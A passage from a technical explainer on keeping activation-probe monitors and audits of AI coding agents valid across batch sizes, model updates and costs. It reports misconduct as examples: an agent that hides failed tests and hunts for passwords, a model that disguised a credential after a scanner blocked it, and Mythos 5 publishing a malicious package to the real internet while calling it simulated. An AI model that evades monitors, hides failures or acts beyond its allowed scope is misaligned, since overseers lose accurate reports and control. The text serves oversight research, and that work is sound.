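| Final normalised activation and token scores | Identical | Identical |
| Full table of attention weights | Not readable | Not readable |

"Identical" means that every bit matched. The attention weights cannot be read without changing the kernel, because fast attention kernels never store the full table.

Many probes read the residual stream, the running total passed between layers. Reading it in fp32 also left the output identical for Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, but other models and kernels can give different results. A company that serves in bf16 should test this read on its own system, because software often merges the addition to the running total with the rescaling that follows.

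A monitor can also affect rounding indirectly, even if the reading itself is harmless. If the monitor uses memory or slows the server, the server may group requests into different batches, which can change the rounding.

### Batch size and number format

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. GPU kernels often split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the model's activations on one user's request can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

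Khatri measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The study trained the probes on activations computed in batches of four, in one number format, then tested them on activations from other set-ups. The formats were fp32, bf16 and fp16, which uses two bytes and has finer steps but a smaller range than bf16.

When the probes read the last token of a fixed prompt, their accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and a direct comparison of individual verdicts found that 0.076% changed, or about one in 1,300. In bf16, a different batch size typically changed the activations by around 1% or less, which was rarely enough to move a score across the threshold.

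Generated text was less stable. The model picks the highest-scoring token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and the top two are often almost tied. Rounding can change the winner, and the model then continues from a different text. The table shows what happened when only the batch size changed:

| Number format | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs | Verdicts that change, reading the prompt | Verdicts that change, reading token 20 |
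|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| fp16 (without Gemma) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| bf16 | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the changed verdicts came from cases where the text itself had changed.

Overall accuracy barely moves because most of these changes cancel out. Across all the set-ups, 2.76% of verdicts changed at token 20, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. Of the changed verdicts, 6,671 changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. The coding agent's company could therefore see a steady alarm rate even though the agent's sessions and the alarms they trigger change from one run to the next.

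Rounding can also affect steering experiments. If the agent hides a failed test in an unsteered run but reports it in a steered one, rounding may have caused the difference, so auditors should compare rates over many runs. They can also run the comparison in fp32, where batch size had no effect on the text or the verdicts in Khatri's tests, and then confirm the result in the format that customers use. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri suggests using kernels that give the same result at every batch size, or reprocessing the finished text in a fixed set-up.

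Gemma failed completely in fp16 because its activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504 and became "not a number" (NaN). Khatri discarded those results. Such a failure can be hard to notice in a monitor, because most software treats a NaN score as not above the threshold, so the monitor would not raise an alert. The company should therefore treat an invalid score as a missing one.

Khatri's batches of 4 to 16 requests are small for a commercial server, and the two tasks were fairly easy. Safety probes that apply strict thresholds to harder cases have less room for error, so their verdicts should change more often.

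### When a monitor acts

A monitor that only records scores gives the agent nothing to react to. When a monitor blocks a tool call, the agent reads the refusal and may look for another way. For example, OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential after a scanner had blocked it. Anything the agent does after a block is partly a response to the block, so it can't show what the agent would have done without a monitor.

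The coding agent's company can measure undisturbed behaviour by counting only what happens before the monitor first blocks an action, or by letting the monitor record without blocking in a sandbox with fake passwords. Even a silent monitor can influence the agent if the system prompt mentions it. When Anthropic suppressed the vector for monitored outputs, Mythos Preview misbehaved more, which suggests that it behaves somewhat better when it represents its outputs as monitored. That effect may be welcome in use, but the auditor's copy then needs the same sentence about the monitor in its system prompt.

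If developers use a monitor's scores to train a model, the monitor may eventually stop measuring what it once did, because the model can learn to avoid triggering it without giving up the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

### Comparisons to run

For each comparison, the company should change only the item in the left column.

| Change | Compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
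| Reading on or off, with the same tokens and batches | Token scores, bit by bit | The reading point alters the calculation |
| Reading on or off, under full load | Batch sizes and how often the generated text differs | The monitor changes how the server groups requests |
| Audit or live number format, with the same tokens | Individual probe verdicts as well as accuracy | The audit's threshold may not suit the live service |
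| Audit or live system prompt | Rate of the behaviour | The audit describes a different product |
| Test or real sessions | Signs of evaluation awareness | The model can tell the two apart |
| Awareness suppressed, a control vector or no steering | Rate of the behaviour | Awareness matters, if only its suppression changes the rate |
| Suppression on or off in real sessions without awareness | Rate of the behaviour | The vector removes more than awareness |
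| Steering on or off | h · u, and success on ordinary tasks | Steering has pushed the model outside its normal range |
| Blocking or only recording, in a sandbox | What the agent does after the first alarm | The agent is reacting to the monitor |

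## How to keep audits and monitors valid after a model update

Suppose the coding agent's company trains its model further on customers' bug reports and releases a new checkpoint. The audit found that the old checkpoint left 20% of visible test failures out of its reports, but the new one's rate may be different. The password probe was also built for the old checkpoint, and it measures one fixed direction in activation space. Further training can move the information about password searches to a different direction, and the probe will keep measuring the old one without producing an error.

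### How often updates spoil a probe's ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes for four tasks, froze them, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and compared each probe's AUROC on the same prompts before and after each update. The study covers 2,520 cells, where each cell is one combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

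The updates were either quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make serving cheaper, or fine-tuning, which is further training. Duan used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. A drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as big.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
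|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization is designed to leave the model's outputs as they were, and fine-tuning is designed to change them, so the contrast makes sense.

The task mattered about as much as the update. Probes for personal data had a big drop in 57% of cells, probes for harmful requests in 36%, probes for high-stakes situations in 21%, and probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe in 8%. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, superficial property that training easily displaces. Some of the updates also trained the models to remove personal data. But training on a behaviour doesn't always spoil its probe, since the last group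 stayed fairly stable even after safety training.

The coding agent's probe reads what the agent writes, which may make it more fragile than a probe that reads the prompt. In a small extra test of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt.

The information itself usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. Engineers run the same texts through both versions of the model and fit a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then reads the converted activation:

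score = σ(w · Ax′ + b)

Duan tried this realignment on 216 cells. 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71. The results were often much better. The personal-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

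### Why the threshold can fail when the ranking holds

Take ten harmless tasks with raw scores of −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and five harmful ones with scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The probe raises an alarm at 2 or above. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

| | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 10% | 80% |
| Every score rises by 3 | 0.98 | 30% | 100% |
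| Every score falls by 3 | 0.98 | 0% | 40% |
| Every score rises by 3, and so does the threshold | 0.98 | 10% | 80% |

The tasks stay in the same order throughout, so the AUROC can't change.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this failure in 16 public updates of open models with up to nine billion parameters. They tested 14 of the updates on one dataset and two on two datasets, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one.

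Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, which only continues text, with the version trained to follow instructions caused the largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the coding agent's false-positive rate per call rose by the same factor, from 0.1% to 1.5%, and calls were independent, its false alarms would go from about 10,000 a day to 140,000.

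The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. That test covered an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next, and the detection rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC again hardly changed (0.978 to 0.973). None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

These counts probably overstate the risk for a company that replaces one chat model with another. Eight of the ten rises came from the first group of nine tests, which all started from base models and used raw text without the chat format. The second group consisted mostly of updates between instruction-following models, and three of its nine thresholds failed. The groups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

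The probe can flag far more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the share flagged rose from 5.3% to 48%. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be legitimate work on login systems.

Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. Shire and Kim model both changes with

new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5, the threshold flags 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, it flags 6.4%. In 63 comparisons, the formula reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 cases, and a version without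 the change in spread did so in 46. It was less accurate where the rate had really moved (17 of 22 cases).

Indirect signs that an update has caused a problem are unreliable. When Llama-3-8B was updated to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate tripled, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.99 out of 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how far a safety direction rotated after distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. For the four largest rotations, of 30° to 35°, the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

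A company can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count the alarms to check whether the monitor's false-positive rate has changed. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check identified 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2%. The check also correctly found no such change in 89% of the other cases.

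### Realign the activations or reset the threshold?

Duan recommends realignment as the default repair. Shire and Kim tried it in the same 18 tests and on nine fine-tuned models of their own. It preserved the ranking but often not the false-positive rate. The rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted A by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and in 13 of 27 when they allowed A only to rotate or reflect the activations. The fit minimises the average error over all activations, but the false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

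The two results are compatible, because realignment restored ranking ability that Duan's repaired probes had largely lost, whereas Shire and Kim's probes had little to restore. Duan also doesn't specify how to fit A, so Shire and Kim had to choose their own methods. Their LoRA updates lowered AUROC less than Duan's did (a median fall of about 0.009 against 0.037), and Shire and Kim can't explain why. Realignment is therefore a reasonable way to repair a probe that ranks badly, but Duan's results are no evidence that the old threshold will work afterwards.

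Resetting the threshold is simpler, and it requires no new labels and no changes to the probe. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests of the first group, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target.

Resetting the threshold after a model update doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. Before the Mistral-7B update, the monitor detected 40% of harmful prompts. After the update, it detected 79% with the old threshold, but only because it flagged far more prompts of every kind. With the threshold reset, it detected 35%.

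The stored set also has to be large enough. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a threshold with only 100 harmless prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and got rates of 4% to 9% on other prompts. About ten of Shire and Kim's 1,000 prompts were above the threshold. The coding agent's company needs 10,000 tasks to get the same number at a rate of 0.1%. These tasks should come from its own traffic, because a concurrent study that Shire and Kim cite found that a reset misses its target when the prompts come from a different population.

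### Probes that carry over to another model

Realignment requires the same texts from both models and a new matrix for every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the matrix by describing each activation relative to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g, do the same for each anchor text to get a₁, a₂ and so on, and compute the angles:

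rᵢ = arccos( g · aᵢ / (‖g‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

With 300 anchors, a model of any size produces a list of 300 angles, and a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's.

After fine-tuning, anchored probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012 and ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081. On the 3B version, anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042 and ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098.

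Moving to a different model was harder. The average AUROC for detecting unsafe replies fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored barely better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B (0.524), although a new probe trained on that model scored 0.787. The losses were larger at a low false-positive rate. In a related safety test, the AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.840, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%.

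That last figure is for a threshold that gives 10% on the new model, so it doesn't show whether the old threshold would still work. An anchored probe could protect the coding agent while engineers label examples from a new model, provided they set its threshold on that model first. The probe also has to read every layer, which adds to the serving cost.

### Checking whether safety training survived

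An update can also weaken the model's own safeguards. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner for this. For each of three safety concepts, it runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model, such as one about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the two groups and measures how far apart they are:

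separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

A result above 3.5 passes. Messenger tested 14 open models and also counted how often each one complied with 20 harmful requests. The scanner's results depended on how somebody had removed the safeguards:

| Model | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training | 5.7 | – | 57% |
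| Base version, without safety training | 0.7 | – | 75% |
| Version with the refusal direction removed from its weights | 3.3 | Strongly rotated | 93% |
| DarkIdol, a version fine-tuned to comply | 5.5 | Preserved | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B with safety training | 4.7 | – | 5% |
| Version with refusals removed by another method | 4.5 | Slightly rotated | 100% |

The thresholds that Messenger recalculated without the model under test classified ten of the 14 models correctly. The measurements are also imprecise because they rest on only 16 pairs. In 26 of 42 cases, the margin of error included the pass mark.

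A second check compares the model with a stored original. It fails a model if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this catches the altered Gemma model. But at the layer the scanner selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model would pass. It fails only at other layers, where the cosine fell as low as 0.70. A cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34°, which is within the range Tsatsos found after ordinary distillation. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a rotated direction alone is poor evidence of tampering.

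DarkIdol passed both checks, but the 20 harmful requests exposed it in two or three minutes. A company should therefore always test a model's behaviour as well.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) examines the weights instead of the activations. The method compares the weight changes since a trusted checkpoint with reference updates whose purpose is known. It separated harmful fine-tuning from matched harmless fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.991.

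### What to repeat after each change

The recommendations in this table are inferred from the studies above. The evidence is much better for probes than for audits, because none of these studies measured how often an audit's conclusions still hold after an update.

| Change | Probe | Audit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | Recount alarms, and reset the threshold if the rate has moved | Repeat the main scenarios and recheck any SAE features used | Probes: the ranking usually survives. Audits: SAE features can break |
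| New system prompt, chat format or tools | Recount alarms, and reset if needed | Repeat the scenarios affected | Probes: no separate test. Audits: behaviour can change |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks | Recount and reset, and train a new probe if detection stays low | Compare the checkpoints, then repeat the scenarios | Probes: tests on small models. Audits: none |
| Fine-tuning on safety or on the monitored behaviour | The same, but expect a larger shift | New audit of that behaviour | Probes: one small experiment on thresholds. Audits: none |
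| Training that used the probe's scores | New probe and newly labelled cases | New audit of that behaviour | Probes: the score can fall while the behaviour persists. Audits: none |
| A different base model | New probe, perhaps with an anchored one as a stopgap | Full new audit | Probes: transfer varies by task and model. Audits: none |

The company should run these checks even after a short update. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B, 25 training steps disturbed the threshold more than 400 did. On a logarithmic scale, training on one set of safety data also disturbed it over five times as much as training on general instructions, though they ran each kind of training only once.

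The row on training with probe scores is based on *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which warns about probes that stay frozen during such training. Resetting the threshold can't fix these probes.

To run the checks, the company needs to store test cases as text, since activations from the old model are of little use on their own:

| Stored cases | Purpose |
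|---|---|
| 20,000 harmless tasks from recent traffic | Half to set the threshold, half to check it |
| Harmless tasks that involve passwords | To find customers who would get many false alarms |
| 400 constructed harmful tasks | To measure detection to within about four percentage points |
| The probe's labelled training examples | To train a new probe |
| The audit's scenarios, contrasting pairs and earlier results | To repeat the audit |

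Shire and Kim's probes read only prompts, which stay the same after an update. The coding agent's stored sessions also contain steps that the old agent wrote, so the new agent should redo a sample of the tasks in case its own steps get different scores.

Suppose that after the training on bug reports, the old threshold flags 0.4% of harmless calls instead of 0.1%. The engineers reset the threshold and find that the probe now detects 62% of the 400 harmful tasks, down from 80%. They then train a new probe on the stored examples. If the new probe detects 79%, the direction had moved and the new probe solves the problem. If it stays near 62%, the examples may no longer resemble what the agent does, and the engineers need to label new ones. A company with hundreds of probes can start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict which ones those are from information available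 before the update. Checking the 30% of cells that the model ranked as riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple lookup table did.

Comparing the two checkpoints can show auditors where to look first. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two checkpoints assign to each next token, which can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even when the checkpoints are run on unrelated text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods, one using a language model and one using an SAE. Both found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Gemini, but missed that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were women. The stored scenarios are therefore still worth running when a comparison finds nothing.

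The audit's tools also need checking. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that quantization can damage SAE features even when the model still predicts text as well as before. Further training can also make an SAE outdated. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), adapting the SAE to the new model can restore accurate reconstructions, but information once held by one feature may now be spread over many. The auditor should therefore check the old feature labels before relying on them.

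The auditor can start by rerunning the coding agent on the 300 tasks that have a visible test failure. If the new checkpoint still leaves out about 20% of the failures, the behaviour has probably persisted, but its cause may have changed. Before claiming that the agent is still hiding the failures, the auditor has to rebuild the concealment direction from the stored pairs and repeat the steering experiment on the new weights.

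## How to divide the work between audits and monitors

The coding agent's company can't repeat every audit at each update or build a probe for every imaginable harm. It can decide where to focus its effort by asking five questions about each risk.

### Five questions about each risk

Engineers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they can't train one to detect a risk that nobody can describe yet. Finding such a risk requires an auditor who searches without a fixed target.

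The rarer a behaviour is, the more tests an audit needs to find it. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests in which the behaviour never appears. An auditor who can run 3,000 tests will reliably find only behaviours that occur about once in 1,000 tasks or more often. Finding rarer behaviours takes a monitor, or a scenario that provokes them.

How soon a check must run depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If the agent leaves a failed test out of a report, the company can send a corrected report the next morning, so a nightly check of the logs is fast enough. If the agent sends a password to an outside server, only a check that runs before the command can help.

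Questions about causes belong in an audit or a replay because answering them requires altering the model. For example, to learn whether the agent hides failed tests or overlooks them, the auditor changes the agent's activations and reruns it, which the company can't do to a customer's session.

How often the model changes affects the schedule more than the choice between an audit and a monitor, because it is the same for all of the agent's risks. If an audit takes six weeks and a new checkpoint arrives every two weeks, each audit report will describe a version that customers no longer use. The company then has to slow its releases or limit the audit to what a monitor can't cover.

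The table applies the first four questions to six risks. The assignments are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose differently.

| Risk | Named in advance? | How rare? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Must the tester alter the model? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves failed tests out of reports | Yes | 1 task in 250 | Usually | Yes, to find the cause | Audit |
| It searches for forbidden passwords | Yes | 1 in 100,000 | No | No | Monitor |
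| It obeys instructions hidden in a customer's file | Yes | Depends on attackers | Often not | No | Both |
| It pursues a hidden aim | Only in outline | Unknown | Perhaps not | Yes | Both, without much assurance |
| A gateway keeps its permits active too long | Yes | Unknown | No | No, the cause is outside the model | Neither |
| Its work gets slightly worse every month | Partly | Invisible in single tasks | Usually | No | Neither alone |

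An audit can measure how easily hidden instructions mislead the agent, and a monitor can block the attacks that still get through. Together, the two checks give less assurance against a hidden aim of the agent's own, because the audit may miss it and the monitor responds only to harmful acts that someone anticipated.

Where neither check is enough, the company needs other evidence. To check the permits, somebody has to read the gateway's settings. To detect a slow decline, the company can compare sessions in groups. Wang and colleagues describe a method that gives a language model a mixture of normal and suspect sessions to compare. This reveals subtle exploits that checks of single sessions consistently miss.

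### What each check costs

An audit costs a fixed sum F for each checkpoint, however many customers use the model. A monitor costs B to build and then a small amount for every task:

monitor cost = B + N(c + f · r)

N is the number of tasks, c the compute per task, f the share of tasks sent to review, and r the cost of one review.

The prices in this example are invented. A checkpoint stays in service for 90 days, so N is 90 million. An audit takes two people six weeks and costs $60,000. The monitor costs $200,000 to build, the probe adds $0.001 of compute per task, and a ten-minute human review costs $10. As before, the probe flags 9,963 tasks a day. If a language model screens these alarms first, at $0.03 each, only 107 a day reach a person.

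| Cost over 90 days | Every alarm goes to a person | A language model screens alarms first |
|---|---|---|
| Building the monitor | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Probe compute | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Language model | – | $27,000 |
| Human review | $8,967,000 | $96,000 |
| Total | $9,257,000 | $413,000 |
| Harmful tasks caught, out of 900 | 720 | 648 |

Human review costs more than the probe's compute when f is greater than c/r, which is one task in 10,000 at these prices. Without the language model, about one task in 100 goes to a person, and review costs 100 times as much as the probe. Adding the language model makes the two costs nearly equal.

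The screening step misses 72 harmful tasks that people would have caught. Catching them would cost an extra $8.8 million, or about $123,000 each. That could be worth paying if a typical case exposed a customer's whole database, but not if it exposed one expired password.

In practice, f depends on what counts as an alarm. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most one in 10,000, raised a moderate alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real session raised an alert of the highest severity. Anthropic flagged a much larger share when it searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. At $10 each, human reviews would have cost $92 million.

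Frequent updates raise the cost of auditing. If the coding agent's company released a new checkpoint every week, it would need 13 audits in 90 days. These would cost $780,000, almost twice as much as the cheaper monitor. The company could instead run a full audit once a quarter and repeat only the most important scenarios each week. Updates also add to the cost of the monitor, because engineers have to recheck its threshold each time.

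A small operator that runs 1,000 tasks a day would pay $200,000 to build the monitor and about $213 to run it for 90 days. The operator could expect about one harmful task in that time, so it would do better to use a monitor that the model's developer already runs.

### From an audit finding to a probe

Suppose the audit has shown that the agent hides failed tests. The company can catch this omission by comparing the agent's report with the test log, so it doesn't need a probe for it. Turning the concealment direction into a probe is worthwhile for concealment that can't be found by checking logs.

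Some of the audit's evidence is lost when its finding is turned into a runtime probe. The auditor showed by steering that the concealment direction affects what the agent reports, but the probe only measures how strongly that direction is present. All of the examples also involve failed tests, so the probe may not respond when the agent conceals a file deletion.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to predict when a recruited agent will give in, has a useful check for this second problem. It trains each probe on five scenarios and tests it on a sixth, changing which scenario is held out each time. It also trains a word-counting classifier on the same labelled cases, to show how much the probe gains from activations rather than from training. The coding agent's engineers could do the same with several kinds of concealment. If the probe detects hidden test failures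 but not hidden file deletions, they should describe it as a probe for hidden test failures.

### From an alarm to a replayed case

When the monitor raises an alarm, the company can replay the session and examine far more of the activations than the monitor did. The replay doesn't need to run any tools, because the log already contains their output.

The replay has to match the original session. *Pre-Crime for Agents* reran every saved prompt through a model's open weights and closely reproduced the model's original replies. An auditor can use the same comparison to catch a missing system prompt or the wrong checkpoint. Oldfield and colleagues also used a batch size of one for both the original run and the replay. This is rarely possible on a busy server, but the rounding differences from larger batches seldom change a probe's classification when the tokens are the same.

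Using a prompt reconstructed from partial records is riskier. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) warns that such a prompt can produce an internal signal that was absent from the original run. The study therefore labels each saved activation to show whether it was computed from the exact original text or from a reconstruction. An auditor should not mix the two without checking that they give similar results.

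Auditors can easily reconstruct a long session wrongly. When a session outgrows the model's input limit, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged possible real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40% after a compaction. An auditor who replays the full log instead of the summary may therefore be examining a state the model was never in.

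The auditor also has to consider tools when testing what the agent would have done under different conditions. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system whose default mode reruns the agent's software with stored model replies but sends its tool calls to the live environment. If the coding agent had deleted a customer's backups, a careless replay in this mode could delete them again. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer mode, in which a new model receives the recorded tool outputs and the software compares its conclusions with the old model's. A company could keep 50 past cases and rerun them at every update. But if the new model asks for a file that the old one never opened, the log won't contain that file's contents.

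The choice of probe affects how much the auditor can learn from an alarm. In tests by Tatsat and Shater, probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on SAE features when the test data resembled the training data, but the SAE features came with labels. For risky tool calls in Gemma 3 27B, the strongest feature was labeled "usernames, passwords, authentication", which would be a good lead in the coding agent's case. For whether the model needed a tool at all, the strongest feature was labeled "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which explains little. The company can run the raw-activation probe live and compute SAE features only when it replays an alarm.

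### From a replayed case to a new audit

Anthropic's follow-up to its July report on security incidents is a published example of most of this process. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but it did. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as simulated while it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed.

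The search that found the first three incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some from runs with internet access. A later search of those found a fourth incident. Anthropic also said at first that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

Replays led to a different explanation. Researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to the malicious package, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11% without the added evidence, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as without it. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a tool's output included a line explicitly placing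 the host on the public internet. The activation verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the environment was real in 44 of 234 actions where the text called it simulated. Anthropic considers this internal evidence inconclusive. Training a probe on those 44 cases would also train it on the verbalizer's mistakes.

Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and based new audit scenarios on this hypothesis. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lies outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real use, partly because the automated auditor was trying to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake.

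The scenarios are now a standard part of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The company also runs an extra classifier on its internal API traffic, with instructions to look for similar incidents. Findings from real incidents were therefore used first in replays, then in an audit, and then in a monitor. However, the incidents were found by searching transcripts, and the new classifier works from instructions, so the case does not show whether an audit finding about activations can be turned into a good live probe.

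OpenAI bases audits more directly on live use. It tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on a set of difficult cases representative of challenging conversations in its production data, because models had begun to score too well on its earlier tests. Such a set includes hard cases but does not reflect how often they occur in live use.

### Can one check replace the other?

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an argument for putting most effort into audits. If developers could reliably detect lies during otherwise comprehensive evaluations, they could find a misaligned model, retrain it and test it again before deployment. Fixing the weights also protects every customer at once, whereas a monitor has to catch each case.

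The argument depends on comprehensive evaluations. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the problem was. A lie detector could not have filled that gap because nobody had run the scenario. A strong audit can make monitoring redundant only where the fault is common enough to appear in tests, the harm is reversible, and the model and its tools stay the same. The coding agent's omitted test failures nearly meet these conditions, but password searches do not.

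Monitoring can't fully replace audits, because a monitor helps only where its operator can tolerate the number of alarms. Anthropic's case does offer some support for relying on monitors alone. When the company tested its monitors on the incidents afterwards, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it tested. But Anthropic doesn't use those classifiers in security evaluations because they flag too much there. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

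Monitoring is also expensive when a fault is common. The coding agent hides about 4,000 test failures a day. Having a person review each one for $10 would cost as much as the whole audit within a day and a half, and the agent would continue hiding failures. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct a deployed system quickly, which leaves no time to retrain the whole model. An audit before release gives developers time to retrain it.

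Developers also need audits to establish whether a monitor can work on a particular model. For example, Anthropic measured how well Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning, which affects how reliable a monitor that reads this reasoning can be. Wang and colleagues warn that training against detection signals can drive misbehaviour into parts of the model's internal state that a lightweight monitor doesn't read. They therefore consider detailed audits of the frozen model essential, though they rate the computing and labour required as "extreme". The FAR.AI essay likewise calls it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

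### Blind spots that both checks share

Suppose the coding agent is capable of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. The audit finds 60 of them and the monitor detects 80. If the two checks failed independently, 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, would escape both. But the engineers trained the monitor on the audit's examples. It detects all 60 kinds that the audit found and only 20 of the other 40, so 20 kinds escape both checks. The correct calculation is

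P(both miss) = P(audit misses) · P(monitor misses, given that the audit missed)

which here is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The separate miss rates of 40% and 20% show only that the joint rate is somewhere between 0% and 20%. To find it, the company has to test both checks on the same behaviours.

The pre-release audits hadn't covered the situation that arose in the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor (a language model that reviews transcripts) on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning also made the monitor miss another model's incident completely, because the harm was apparent only from what that model had written. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning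 and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

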